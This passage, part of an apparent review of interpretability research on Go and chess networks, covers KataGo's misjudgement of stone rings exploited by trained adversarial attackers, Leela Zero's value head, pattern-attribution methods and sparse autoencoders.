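A toy calculation illustrates the idea, though it is not a measurement of KataGo. A ring of 24 stones runs around the edge of a 7×7 square, and one stone borders the group's only eye. At each convolution, every stone takes the clockwise count it has just received, adds 1 if it borders the eye, and passes the result to the next stone clockwise. It does the same anticlockwise. Its eye count is the sum of the two counts it receives, plus 1 if it borders the eye. The table compares the ring with an open chain of 24 stones that has an eye at one end.

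| Convolutions so far | Open chain, 12 stones from the eye | Ring, opposite the eye | Ring, 6 stones from the eye | Ring, beside the eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 18 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 24 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 36 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The stone opposite the eye has a count of two after 12 convolutions, because information about the same eye reaches it from both sides and is counted twice. After 24 convolutions, or about 12 blocks, every stone in the ring has a count of at least two. A network with this count would treat the ring as permanently safe, with no need for defensive moves. Removing one stone turns the ring into an open chain, and the count returns to one everywhere.

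A trained network need not follow this scheme. Each layer has its own weights, so only some layers could pass counts along, and the activations could be fractions instead of whole numbers. But Wu's account explains why training would leave the error in place. A correct method would have to record which parts of a ring a subtotal has already passed through, which would use more of the network's capacity and help only in positions that almost never occur.

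Some evidence suggests that the ring itself matters. Wu edited many of the misjudged positions so that the surrounding stones no longer formed a closed loop but the group inside remained surrounded, and KataGo then evaluated them correctly. This happened whether the ring's liberties were mostly on the outside or shared with the group inside, so neither the surrounded group nor the location of the liberties explains the error.

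KataGo's input planes suggest that the network is more likely to be overcounting the ring's eyes than its liberties. Shortly before the capture, the planes mark the ring as having three liberties, then two, yet KataGo often remained confident until one move before the capture. An inflated liberty count could explain this confidence only if the network ignored those marks. An inflated eye count fits better, because a group with two eyes is safe even when those eyes are its only two liberties.

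### How to test the explanation

Wu edited the board and examined the network's output, which does not show what the planes contain. A linear probe could test Wu's explanation more directly. It would be trained on ordinary groups to predict the number of eyes from the activations at a single stone, then applied to rings. If Wu is right, the predicted number should rise from one to two or more through the layers, and should stay at one when the ring is open. In the toy calculation, the first double count takes half as many convolutions as the ring has stones, so the rise should also come in later layers for larger rings.

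Testing KataGo on rings without any eye would separate the two versions of the hypothesis. Counting eyes repeatedly around such a ring still gives zero, so if KataGo also treats these rings as safe, it must be overcounting something else, such as liberties. The rings need to have no prospect of an eye, because Wu suggests that a network may also pass on partial eye counts.

Eyes are hard to label correctly when a group forms a closed ring, because the ring can change which eyes are real. An eye is false if the opponent can force its owner to fill it to save some of the stones around it. But if those stones also connect the long way around a ring, the owner does not have to fill it, and two eyes that look false can keep the whole group alive. Go players call such a group a two-headed dragon. Some of the positions Wu chose for retraining KataGo showed the same ring with different numbers of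 these eyes. If a probe is trained on labels that leave out this exception, its results would show errors where the network is right.

Activation patching could then test whether the network uses the repeated count. A researcher would run KataGo on a board with a closed ring and copy in activations from the matching open-ring board, only at one or two stones where the ring opens and only in the early layers. If this interrupts a count travelling around the ring, KataGo's evaluation should fall even though the ring on the board is still closed. The board could also contain a two-headed dragon for comparison, since that group is safe and its evaluation should not fall for the same reason.

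### What retraining changed

Since December 2022, some of KataGo's self-play games have started from positions with cyclic groups. The share was 0.08% at first and later grew to a few tenths of a percent. Within two months, Wu saw large changes in how the network judged many of these positions. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 400 games against a retrained network that used search.

The researchers then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games against that network at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing a ring, but on one side of the board instead of in a corner, so the network had not fully learned to judge rings. The attacker's win rate against the old network fell from 97% to 56%, so its method did not work equally well against every version.

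Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested newer versions of KataGo and two other defences. KataGo's December 2023 network never lost to the original attacker, but training the attacker further, with 8% of the computation used for the defence, raised its win rate to 92%. KataGo's developers added new attack positions to the training data in February 2024. Another attacker still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits, using a larger and more elongated ring.

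For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a network and an attacker against each other in nine rounds. In each round, the network played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker. With a small amount of search, it usually beat every attacker it had trained against, but the final attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Another attacker, trained separately with less than 5% of the computation used to train the network, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

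All nine attackers used rings. The rings differed in size, location and the group inside, but a human player would find them about equally easy to handle. Wu points out that rings can also differ in their eyes, liberties, kos and surrounding groups, which gives an enormous number of combinations. Self-play covers comparable variety in ordinary fights, but the networks do not apply enough of what they learn there to rings. Retraining evidently taught them to judge particular kinds of ring, but not how to count around rings in general.

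### Networks without the convolutional limit

Wu attributed the error partly to convolutions. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a vision transformer, which can pass information directly between distant points. It had 16 layers and learned from self-play. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website about these attacks, rates the transformer just short of superhuman with 32,768 visits per move.

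The original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11×11. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions do not cause the weakness and suggest that training by self-play may be responsible. They leave open whether a much deeper transformer would avoid the weakness.

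This result rules out the simplest version of Wu's explanation, that only networks limited to passing information between neighbouring points make the error, but double counting remains possible. A transformer still has to determine which stones belong to the same group, and may do this by combining larger and larger sections of a chain. If two sections of a ring both include the same eye and the network adds their counts, it makes the same mistake in fewer steps. Almost all groups in its training games are open chains too, so training would rarely correct this. Wu had said before the experiment that a transformer might or might not do better. Nobody has shown that the transformer's internal error is the same as KataGo's.

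Combining the two kinds of layer may help. Ju and colleagues had the convolutional and mixed networks from their ladder experiment each play 720 games against the original attacker, starting from 24 positions with rings. The attacker won 70.4% of games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one.

They also trained both networks to predict the final owner of each point, with +1 for Black and −1 for White. The mean squared error for the rings fell from 2.58 to 1.07 in the mixed network. A confident wrong answer has an error of 4, and an answer of 0, which favours neither player, has an error of 1, so the mixed network did slightly worse than answering 0 everywhere. It may have given answers near 0 for most of the rings, or it may have been right about nearly three quarters of them and confidently wrong about the rest. The second explanation would fit its losses to the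 attacker.

These results do not conflict with those of Tseng and colleagues, because Ju and colleagues did not retrain the attacker against their networks, and the pure transformer also lost few games before the attacker trained against it. The mixed network's 23.9% may therefore understate how often an adapted attacker would win. Both networks were small and learned from human games, so it is unclear whether a large network trained by self-play would keep the advantage.

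KataGo has changed considerably since the 2024 tests, and in April 2026 its public training run began using a new, very strong large network. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of whether a newly trained attacker can still beat this network or KataGo's transformer models with a ring, or whether these models have planes that behave like M4 and K15.

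## How much of the verdict on who is winning can be read?

M4 and K15, the two KataGo planes that react to rings, may simply track which player is ahead. Knowing how a network estimates the winner would help to check this. Du traced the last steps of that estimate in Leela Zero by working backwards from the value head's output.

### From one number back to 256 planes

The value head turns the last stack of planes into a single number in four steps:

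1. A 1×1 convolution mixes the 256 planes from layer 39 into one 19×19 plane, which Du calls the value board. A ReLU sets its negative numbers to zero.
2. A linear layer computes 256 numbers, the value features. Each is a weighted sum of the 361 activations on the value board, plus a constant, and another ReLU removes the negative ones.
3. A second linear layer multiplies each value feature by a weight and adds up the results.
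4. A function called tanh squeezes this sum into the range from −1 to 1.

Tanh preserves the sign and order of its inputs, so the sum in step 3 already determines the verdict. In one of Du's examples, with White to move, the sum is −1.72 and the output after tanh is −0.938, which means White has about a 3% chance of winning.

Value features are never negative, so the sign of a feature's weight in step 3 determines which player it favours. Six features have positive weights and push the verdict towards the player to move, while 49 have negative weights and push it towards the opponent. The other 201 have weights smaller than 0.0000001 in magnitude, so one of these features would have to exceed 100,000 to change the sum by 0.01. Training for programs of this type usually penalises large weights, which probably shrank these to almost nothing because they did not improve the predictions.

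The verdict on any position therefore depends on 55 numbers. The features differ in size and the constants can offset them, so the imbalance between 6 and 49 does not bias the verdict toward a loss.

### Two checkerboards

Du then drew the weights that connect the value board to these 55 features. All 55 drawings show checkerboard-like patterns. The patterns for the six positive features are shifted by one column from those for the 49 negative ones, so points that favour the player to move alternate with points that favour the opponent.

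In a row of four neighbouring points, for example, such a code might use the positive features to add up the activations at points 1 and 3, and the negative features to add up those at points 2 and 4.

| Activations at the four points | Positive sum | Negative sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 2, 1 | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| 1, 2, 1, 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 |

Both rows have the same average activation but lead to opposite verdicts. An observer who looked for bright areas on the value board would miss the difference. High activation at D4 also does not necessarily mean that anything at D4 is good for either player, because the network may use that point only to store part of a judgement about the whole board.

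The patterns also explain why Du so often saw checkerboards when drawing Leela Zero's planes. Du could not explain where they come from. Checkerboards are a common flaw in networks that generate images. In 2016, Odena and colleagues traced them to layers whose filters skip points, which makes neighbouring windows overlap unevenly. Other researchers linked some similar patterns to pooling. Neither cause applies to Leela Zero, because its filters never skip a point and it has no pooling.

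Leela Zero's design limits the possible explanations. The weights in the linear layer belong to fixed points, so the checkerboard has to stay in the same place in every game. A convolution applies the same filter everywhere, so it cannot distinguish odd columns from even ones without information from the edge of the board. At the centre point, K10, the nearest position off the board is 10 steps away, and information needs at least five blocks to travel that far. The network presumably builds the pattern inwards from the edges. Because 19 is odd, patterns that start from opposite edges match when they meet. This explains how a checkerboard could form, but not why training would produce one instead of, say, storing positive evidence on the left half of the board and negative evidence on the right.

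Du also often saw planes with high activations along the edges and suspected that some of them contribute to the verdict, but had no specific hypothesis about what they represent.

### A known location without reasons

We can be more certain about where Leela Zero stores its verdict than about where it stores its judgement of ladders. The later steps of the value head receive only the value board, so copying that board from a won position into a lost one would change the output completely. But this result would follow from the network's design, whereas Du had to discover the effect of channel 118 by experiment.

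The reasons for the verdict are in the earlier planes that the network combines into the value board. In the policy head, Du found a few planes with large weights, such as channel 166, which resembles the final choice of moves. The value head spreads its weights more evenly. All 256 planes have weights above 0.00001, and when Du drew the planes with the largest weights, none was a readable map of who is ahead. The value board may combine territory, weak groups, captures and many other things, but the weights don't identify what each plane represents.

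Territory is the most obvious candidate. Just before a game ends, the winner depends only on the score, so the value head must somehow take account of who controls which points. Du suggested constructing finished positions in which moving a few stones changes the winner, but had not tried it. In a comment on the study, Wu thought the network almost certainly calculates something close to territory, probably adjusted for how secure each area is. Wu's evidence came from a different network, GoNN, which has territory-like planes.

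### KataGo's ownership and score outputs

Another way to get readable information is to train the network to output it. In addition to the winner, KataGo predicts the final owner of every point and the final score. Its training games continue to the end instead of stopping when one side resigns, so that the correct owners and score are known.

For ownership, training minimizes

ownership loss = −(1.5 / number of points) × Σ ln(probability given to the point's actual owner),

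with a small adjustment for points that neither player owns alone. Suppose KataGo expects to win a game but loses because a group covering 40 points dies. The result alone tells the network that its evaluation was wrong, but not which part of the board it misjudged. With the ownership loss, suppose the network gave the correct owner a probability of 0.1 at each of the 40 points and 0.9 everywhere else. The correction at a point is proportional to the error in its probability, so it is nine times as strong at the 40 misjudged points as at the others.

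Wu uses two losses for the score. One rewards the network for giving a high probability to the exact score. The other compares the cumulative probabilities, so that a near miss is penalized less than a large error. This second loss is 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 if the network is certain of a score that is 2 points off, and 0.4 if it is certain of one that is 20 points off.

These extra targets made KataGo learn faster. In runs of about two days, the version without them finished 190 Elo points behind the full version, which would win about 75% of games between the two. The version without them needed 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. Wu removed six components of KataGo in separate runs, and removing these targets weakened it the most. The targets also kept helping to the end of the runs, when the networks were already about as strong as human professionals. Wu attributes the benefit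 to more precise feedback and suggests that, in general, when a result is a sum or combination of smaller events, predicting those events should help a network learn to predict the result.

### Why an ownership map does not explain the verdict

KataGo calculates its ownership map and its chance of winning separately from the same planes, although the map looks like an explanation of the winning chances. In the 20-block network that Wu describes, the value head first computes 48 planes. At each point, a weighted sum of the 48 activations gives the predicted owner. For the chance of winning, the network averages each plane over the whole board and feeds the averages into two further layers. No part of the training loss directly requires the two outputs to agree.

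The win estimate could still use ownership. Summing the 48 averages with the ownership output's weights gives the average ownership score before tanh. A researcher could check whether the network does this by comparing the win estimate's weights with the ownership output's. KataGo cannot use a checkerboard code like Leela Zero's at this stage, because averaging discards the location of every activation.

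Even a perfect ownership map does not determine who is likely to win. Suppose Black leads by 4.5 points on the settled part of the board, komi included, and each player has a 50% chance of owning each of 20 other points, so the map shows 0 at each of them. If the 20 points form one group that lives or dies as a whole, Black wins by 24.5 points or loses by 15.5, so Black's chance of winning is 50%. If they are 20 separate points decided independently, Black needs only 8 of them to win, and the chance is 87%. The map is identical in both cases because it does not show which points depend on each other.

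The ownership map also doesn't show how the network arrived at its predictions. If the map shows a group as dead, the network may have detected a missing eye, counted liberties in a capturing race, or recognized a shape from training. When KataGo misjudges a ring of stones, for example, the map can show which stones the network wrongly predicts will survive, but not the miscount that caused the error.

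KataGo's search also aims for more than a win. It adds a bonus for the score, which Wu defines as

score bonus = *c* × (2/π) × arctan((*x* − *x*₀) / 19)

on a full-size board. Here *x* is the final score difference, *x*₀ is the difference the network expected at the start of the search, and *c* was 0.5 at first and later 0.4. With *c* = 0.4, finishing 19 points better than expected brings a bonus of 0.2. A win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, so this bonus is worth as much as 10 percentage points in the chance of winning. Someone who could explain the win estimate completely would still not know why KataGo prefers one winning move to another.

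### Which stones work with a new move?

In *Explaining AlphaGo*, Ling, Ma and colleagues (2019) tried to divide the evaluation of ELF OpenGo's value network among the stones on the board. Whenever a player places a stone, their method estimates which other stones help the new stone affect the evaluation.

To narrow down the area, the researchers first trained "student" networks, built much like the value network, to imitate its output from only part of the board, using either four overlapping 13×13 regions or nine overlapping 10×10 regions. Another network learned to weight the students so that their combined response to a new stone matched the value network's. For each new stone, the researchers then picked the 13×13 region and the 10×10 region that contributed most to this response.

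Ling and colleagues traced contributions within a network from the output back to the stones. If an activation is the sum of several inputs and a constant, each input receives a share of the credit in proportion to what it added. For example, if two inputs add 3 and 1 and the constant is −1, the activation is 3, and the inputs receive 75% and 25% of its credit. The method also reduces the credit of activations that the new stone hardly affects. If the stone changes an activation from 2 to 3, only a third of the credit counts. They added up the maps from the value network and the two chosen students.

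To evaluate the maps, Ling and colleagues asked 4-dan Go players to rate how strongly each existing stone was related to the new one. The Jaccard similarity between the players' ratings and the maps was 0.3633, where 1 means identical and 0 means no overlap. Under the usual version of this measure for such ratings, this means the two distributions shared about 53% of their total weight. Ling and colleagues report no baseline, and a map that simply gave more weight to stones near the new one might also have scored fairly well, because stones usually interact with their neighbours.

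The players also rated the maps directly, giving them an average of 3.7 out of 5, between "acceptable" and "good". They suggested reasons for the highlighted stones, for example that a black stone helps the new one escape, or that a white stone has lost space to make eyes. These reasons came from the players, not from the network. As Ling and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows the correct explanation for a move, and players disagree. A good rating therefore shows that a strong player finds a map plausible, not that the map correctly describes the network's computation.

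Another problem is that a student might reproduce the value network's output by different means. The maps are also hard to read as evidence for one side. A white stone can receive a positive score for Black, perhaps because White wasted a move by placing it badly, so Ling and colleagues show only the size of each score, not its sign.

### Patterns of several stones

The value of a stone in Go often depends on other stones, so dividing the evaluation among single stones loses information. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, divided KataGo's evaluation among groups of stones instead. They measure White's advantage *v* in log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is White's chance of winning. For a set of stones *S*, the interaction is

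I(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) × *v*(*T*),

where the sum runs over every subset *T* of *S*, including the empty one. |*S*| is the number of stones in *S*, and *v*(*T*) is the evaluation after removing all the stones under study except those in *T*. The interaction is the part of the evaluation that appears only when all the stones in *S* are present.

The table works this out for three invented stones, A, B and C.

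| Stones present | White's advantage *v* | Interaction of exactly these stones |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0 | |
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| A, B | 1.5 | 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| A, C | 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0 |
| B, C | 0.1 | 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0 |
| A, B, C | 2.0 | 2.0 − 1.5 − 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.6 |

Stones A and B are worth 0.8 more together than separately. Stone C adds nothing alone or with only one of them, but it adds another 0.6 when both are there, perhaps because it completes a net around an enemy group. All the interactions add up to 2.0, the evaluation with all three stones on the board.

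Zhou and colleagues also allow "or" patterns, which have their full effect when any one of their stones is present. For example, either of the two ladder breakers at K10 and Q16 is enough to save White's stone. Heat maps that remove one stone at a time miss both, but a single "or" pattern describes them exactly.

The number of possible patterns doubles with every additional stone, so the researchers studied only ten stones per position, five of each colour, and left the others in place. Ten stones still require 1,024 evaluations per position, and 100 would require more than 10³⁰.

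Zhou and colleagues found that in 50 positions from KataGo's games against itself, more than 90% of the interactions were small, and about 100 to 250 strong patterns were usually enough to explain a position. That is far fewer than the roughly 2,000 possible "and" and "or" patterns, but it is still a lot for ten stones, and each set of patterns describes only one position.

The evidence that the patterns reproduce the network's output is weaker than it looks. A plot shows the sum of the patterns closely following KataGo's evaluation on all 1,024 boards, but the formula for this test adds up all the patterns, including the weak ones. Such a sum reproduces any function almost exactly, whether or not the network uses patterns. The finding that most interactions are small is more informative.

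Even this result depends partly on choices in the method. When the ten stones included many more of one colour than the other, KataGo's evaluation levelled off, which produced many complicated patterns of six or more stones. Zhou and colleagues therefore subtracted a trained correction for each degree of imbalance. They also chose the split between "and" and "or" patterns that minimised the total size of the interactions, and they could add a penalty on patterns with six to ten stones. The method may shift each evaluation by up to 0.38, enough to turn a chance of 50% into 59%. The simple patterns may be a convenient description of the evaluation rather than the steps KataGo uses to compute it.

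The boards are also unusual, since only 252 of the 1,024 combinations of the ten stones under study contain equal numbers of black and white. As with heat maps, removing stones can create positions that never occur in games.

### What the Go players could and could not explain

Hundreds of patterns are too many to learn from, so Zhou and colleagues looked for combinations of stones that occur in many of them. They score a combination by adding up a share of the interaction from each pattern that contains it. The share is the fraction of the pattern's stones that belong to the combination. In the three-stone example, the pair A and B gets all of its own interaction (0.8) and two thirds of the one it shares with C (0.4), for a score of 1.2.

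The researchers scored 50 combinations with guidance from professional Go players, who also co-wrote the paper. Some scores matched what the players would have expected. In one position, a combination was worth less to White with an extra white stone, and the players agreed that this stone was a wasted move.

The players found other scores confusing. In one position, stones 6, 7 and 8 favoured White by 1.00, but stones 3, 6 and 7 favoured Black by 1.15. In another, stones 1, 2, 3 and 4 favoured White by 1.34, but replacing stone 4 with stone 9 gave Black an advantage of 1.71. The players also thought one black stone was valuable, but it scored as a poor move.

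Zhou and colleagues hope that such cases contain Go knowledge that humans lack, but the cases could equally come from unrealistic boards or from the way the method divides the credit. Researchers could test this by teaching the patterns to players and then testing the players on new positions, as Schut and colleagues did with chess grandmasters. If a pattern helped players judge new positions, it would be more than an artefact, although the players might still be unable to say why it works.

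### The challenge to know everything

Daniel Filan (2021), in *Challenge*, proposed a concrete test of whether people can understand advanced neural networks, which is to know literally everything that the best Go program knows about Go. Filan named KataGo as the best program available to the public. Knowing everything that last year's best program knows would not count, though Filan offered a "silver medal" for doing this with any program that had been the best at some point after the challenge began.

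Filan also wrote that a successful person should be able to predict, without running the program, how it would respond to any new strategy, such as copying its moves on the opposite side of the board. They should also be able to write a new program that plays the same way without copying the network's numbers.

In a reply, the forum user interstice argued that this is probably impossible. Much of a program's knowledge might consist of a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the board that happens to predict the winner. The weights need not follow any simple rule, so the shortest way to state them may be to list them all.

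Two players can agree on all the relevant factors and still disagree about who is winning, because they weigh those factors differently. Suppose they agree that Black is six points ahead in territory but has a weak group. If the weakness is worth five points, Black is ahead, and if it is worth eight, White is. In Leela Zero, we can read the 256 weights that produce the value board, but we do not know what most of the 256 planes represent.

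Several people suggested easier versions of the challenge. Paul Christiano described a "lazy" version, in which a system can answer any question about what the program knows, but nobody has to hold all the answers in their head. KataGo's ownership output already does this for one question, who will own a given point. The user gjm proposed that a procedure that explains any single decision in terms people can understand might be enough, as long as the explanations fit together. The combinations that confused the Go players do not yet meet this condition. Nisan asked whether a program's knowledge could fit into a one-year course for professionals. The course would leave out many details but could build on concepts they already have.

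Richard Ngo objected that the word "know" was too vague. Some of a program's abilities may resemble an athlete's instincts, which nobody could realistically turn into a list of statements. Filan replied that the statements could be as simple as "do this in that case", but expected the challenge to take at least ten person-years.

Donald Hobson replied that the same kind of network, retrained from different random starting weights, might play equally well but choose different moves in many positions. No principle of Go would explain those differences, so the only way to reproduce them exactly would be to copy the weights. Filan was willing to accept an inexact description of the program's responses if it captured all the relevant details. For the 2021 version of KataGo, one relevant detail would have been that it treated large rings of stones as safe, which researchers discovered only after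 training another program to beat it.

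## Is a single plane the right unit to read?

Wu labelled GoNN's pooled planes one at a time, and Du traced most of a ladder judgement to channel 118. Both approaches work best if a network keeps each concept in its own plane. But a network could also spread one concept over 50 planes or put several in one, which would make a drawing of a single plane misleading.

### Why a fact might stay in one plane

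Leela Zero applies a ReLU to every plane after each block, which ties information to particular planes. Suppose two planes have activations of 1 and 3 at some intersection. Without the ReLU, the network could just as well store their sum and difference, each divided by √2, because the next convolution could recover the original numbers. The stored values would be 2.83 and −1.41. The ReLU changes −1.41 to 0, and the same recovery step then gives 2 and 2, so the information about which number was larger is lost.

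Some mixtures do survive the ReLU. If *a* and *b* are never negative, a network can store *a* + *b* in one plane and *b* in another. The ReLU leaves both unchanged, and subtracting the second from the first recovers *a*. Someone looking at the first plane alone would see it respond to two different facts.

KataGo has no ReLU after the addition, so its stack can hold negative numbers. But a ReLU acts on each plane separately before every convolution in a block, so the planes can't be mixed freely either.

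Keeping a fact in the same plane also takes no computation, while moving it would require a block to add it to one plane and subtract it from another. This may explain Du's finding that most of Leela Zero's planes keep their role for many layers, though some change it.

McGrath and colleagues found both patterns in AlphaZero's chess network, which applies its ReLU in the same place. For single activations, they calculated the covariance with each input number *x*:

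cov(*z*, *x*) = average of *z* × *x* − (average of *z*) × (average of *x*)

The result is positive if the activation *z* tends to be higher when a certain piece is on a certain square. The analysis used 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. One activation at the square e4 was associated with opposing pawns in the centre from the first of the 20 layers to the last. Another activation at e4 was associated first with an opposing bishop in the centre, in later layers with an opposing pawn on e4, and finally with a knight on c3 that attacks e4. A label for this second activation based on the first layer would therefore be wrong for the last.

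Covariance can also pick up pieces that an activation does not respond to. For example, one first-layer activation detects a pattern around e4 that occurs mostly in openings. Its covariances also showed rooks in the corners, because rooks have usually not moved yet in the opening.

### Planes that hold a plan

The best evidence for reading single planes comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* examines a convolutional network with three layers of 32 planes each. It runs these layers three times before each move and carries the planes over to the next move.

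The researchers inspected all 96 planes and classified 59 as path planes. A typical path plane has high values on the squares from which a box will later move right. Another 16 hold the next move or the locations of objects, and the researchers could not label the remaining 21.

To test these labels, they erased what chosen planes had carried over from the previous move and let the network recompute those planes from the current board. Erasing the 59 path planes lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 planes. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path planes still lowered the share by 41.3%, so the number of planes erased does not fully explain the gap.

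They also edited planes to make the network choose a different move, using 10,000 moves, and compared the results with edits based on linear probes from earlier work.

| What the researchers edited | Share of successful edits |
|---|---|
| Planes that hold the next move for the whole board | 99.7% |
| Planes that hold the next move at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Path planes for boxes | 86.3% |
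| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Path planes for the player | 53.2% |
| Probe for player movement | 20.7% |

The path planes for the player matter only when the player is not pushing a box. The test also included cases where the player was pushing one, which lowered the planes' score. Even so, editing the planes worked better than editing with the probes for both kinds of movement.

Knowing what the planes hold also helped the researchers read the weights. Some filters copy the activation in a path plane one square further in the plane's direction, so a planned path grows square by square. Obstacles produce negative values that stop the path. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, but when the researchers multiplied these filters by 1.4, it could keep longer paths stable and solved a 40×40 level.

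The planes between the network's first two convolutions could not be read individually. There is no ReLU or similar function between these convolutions, so the network could mix the planes in any way without changing the result. The researchers therefore multiplied the weights of successive convolutions together and interpreted the combined filters.

Leela Zero may be harder to read in this way. The Sokoban network uses the same filters on every pass, so a plane has to keep its meaning from one pass to the next. In Leela Zero, each of the 40 blocks has its own filters, so a later block can use a plane differently. Even the Sokoban network has 20 path planes for the four directions in which a box can move. Some of these planes cover the near future and others the distant future, which lets the network plan for two boxes that cross the same square in different directions.

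### More concepts than planes

Anthropic (2023) argued that a neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand, because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example is a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In a convolutional network, all the neurons that share a filter form a plane, so the argument applies to planes too.

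One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has planes by giving each concept its own combination of planes. Suppose two planes, P and Q, have to store three facts about a point. The last three columns show how a later layer could recover the facts.

| What is true of the point | P | Q | Weak group: ReLU(P − Q) | Border: ReLU(Q − P) | Breaker: ReLU(P + Q − 1) |
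|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is near a weak group | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| It is on an unfinished border | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It holds a ladder breaker | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| It is near a weak group and on a border | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (wrong) |

The code works only when no more than one of the three facts is true at a time. If a point is near a weak group and also on a border, the network wrongly treats it as a ladder breaker. Superposition is therefore most useful for concepts that rarely occur together. A set of 256 planes allows far more than 256 combinations that overlap only slightly, so the errors can be much smaller.

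A plane can respond to several concepts without superposition. In the earlier mixture of *a* + *b* and *b*, the first plane responds to both facts, but the two planes store only two facts, and these can always be told apart.

### Splitting the stack into factors

If concepts are combinations of planes, a researcher can search for the combinations directly. McGrath and colleagues did this for AlphaZero with non-negative matrix factorization:

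1. They ran the network on 10,000 chess positions and wrote down the 256 activations at each of the 64 squares. For each layer, this gives a table *Z* with 640,000 rows and 256 columns.
2. They looked for 36 factors, each a list of 256 numbers that gives the strength of every plane in the factor.
3. They gave every square 36 weights, one per factor, so that the weighted sum of the factors came as close as possible to the square's activations. In symbols, they minimized ‖*Z* − *ΩF*‖², where *Ω* holds the weights and *F* the factors. None of these numbers may be negative.
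4. They drew each factor's weights on the chessboard, as one would draw a plane.

For example, three planes might have the factors (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). A square with weights of 1 and 0.5 on these factors has activations of (2, 1.5, 1.5). Both factors contribute to the middle plane, so a drawing of that plane would mix them, while a separate drawing of each factor would not.

One factor in the first layer marked squares that a piece could reach by moving up to three squares diagonally towards the upper right. A factor in the third layer counted how many opposing pieces could move to each square, which would help evaluate exchanges. Another seemed to mark good moves for the current player, including capturing an undefended queen.

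Most factors in the later layers remain unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that they may have chosen the wrong number of factors, that information may no longer be stored at the square it concerns, or that some factors are too complex to understand without the earlier layers. The method also uses only 36 factors for 256 planes, so it summarizes the planes and cannot list more concepts than there are planes.

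### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can look for more concepts than there are planes. It is a small second network that rewrites a list of activations *h* as a longer list of features *f*, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from the features. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, gives the simplest version:

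*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)

*ĥ* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d

loss = average of (‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ × Σ |*fᵢ*|)

The first part of the loss penalizes errors in the reconstruction *ĥ*, and the second penalizes active features. A larger λ means fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction. Each column of *W*_d gives the combination of planes for one feature.

Suppose the autoencoder for the two planes in the superposition example has a feature for each fact, with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). With activations of (1, 1) and λ = 0.1, using the weak-group and border features gives a penalty of 0.2, while using the breaker feature alone gives a penalty of 0.1. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the loss is lower with the breaker feature, even if the point is really near a weak group and on a border. The penalty reflects an assumption that a description with fewer features is more likely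 to be right, and here that assumption leads to the same mistake the network makes.

The penalty also makes features smaller than they should be. If a feature should equal 1 and its column has length 1, the loss is (1 − *f*)² + 0.1*f*, which is lowest at *f* = 0.95. Training can also reduce the penalty by halving a feature and doubling its column, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. To prevent this, Poupart multiplied each feature's penalty by the length of its column.

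Poupart applied the method to convolutional networks from Leela Chess Zero to look for features that reflect planning. Each training example paired a position with a later one, either from a line of play the program preferred or from a worse line. An additional loss divided the features into two sets. It encouraged features in the common set to be the same for both lines and discouraged features in the other set from being active in both.

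The autoencoder had 2,048 features for 256 planes. On average, 73 features were active, and the reconstruction accounted for 81% of the variation in the activations. To find out how much the missing 19% affects the choice of move, a researcher would have to run the rest of the network on the reconstruction.

Some features looked meaningful. One seemed related to threats by rooks and another to the protection of pieces, but Poupart picked these examples by hand. Other features were less useful. One was active mostly on the corner square a1, whatever the position, and another was active almost everywhere on the boards from one line of play and inactive on a different board.

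The features meant to distinguish the lines did so only weakly. A probe on them identified the better line with an F1 score of 0.566, against 0.537 for a probe on the common features. F1 combines precision, the share of positive answers that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases found. If both lines are equally common, random guessing scores about 0.5.

### Checking features against a known board

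Poupart had to judge by eye what most features meant. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues automated this for two transformers, ChessGPT for chess and OthelloGPT for the board game Othello. Both networks predict the next move from a written list of moves. They never receive the board, so they must compute its state from the moves. The researchers wrote programs to check about 1,000 properties of the board, from "there is a knight on f3" to "a piece is pinned".

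For each property, they found the feature that predicted it with the highest F1 score, then averaged these scores. In a separate test, they reconstructed whole boards from features that were right at least 95% of the time when active. Autoencoders trained on the real networks did much better in both tests than those trained on networks with random weights, but they did not match linear probes, which recovered the chess pieces with an F1 score of 0.98. The autoencoders therefore probably missed some of what the networks represent about the board.

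Results for more complex properties varied widely. The features' F1 score was 0.92 for predicting whether an en passant capture (a special pawn capture) was available, but only 0.20 for predicting whether a piece was pinned.

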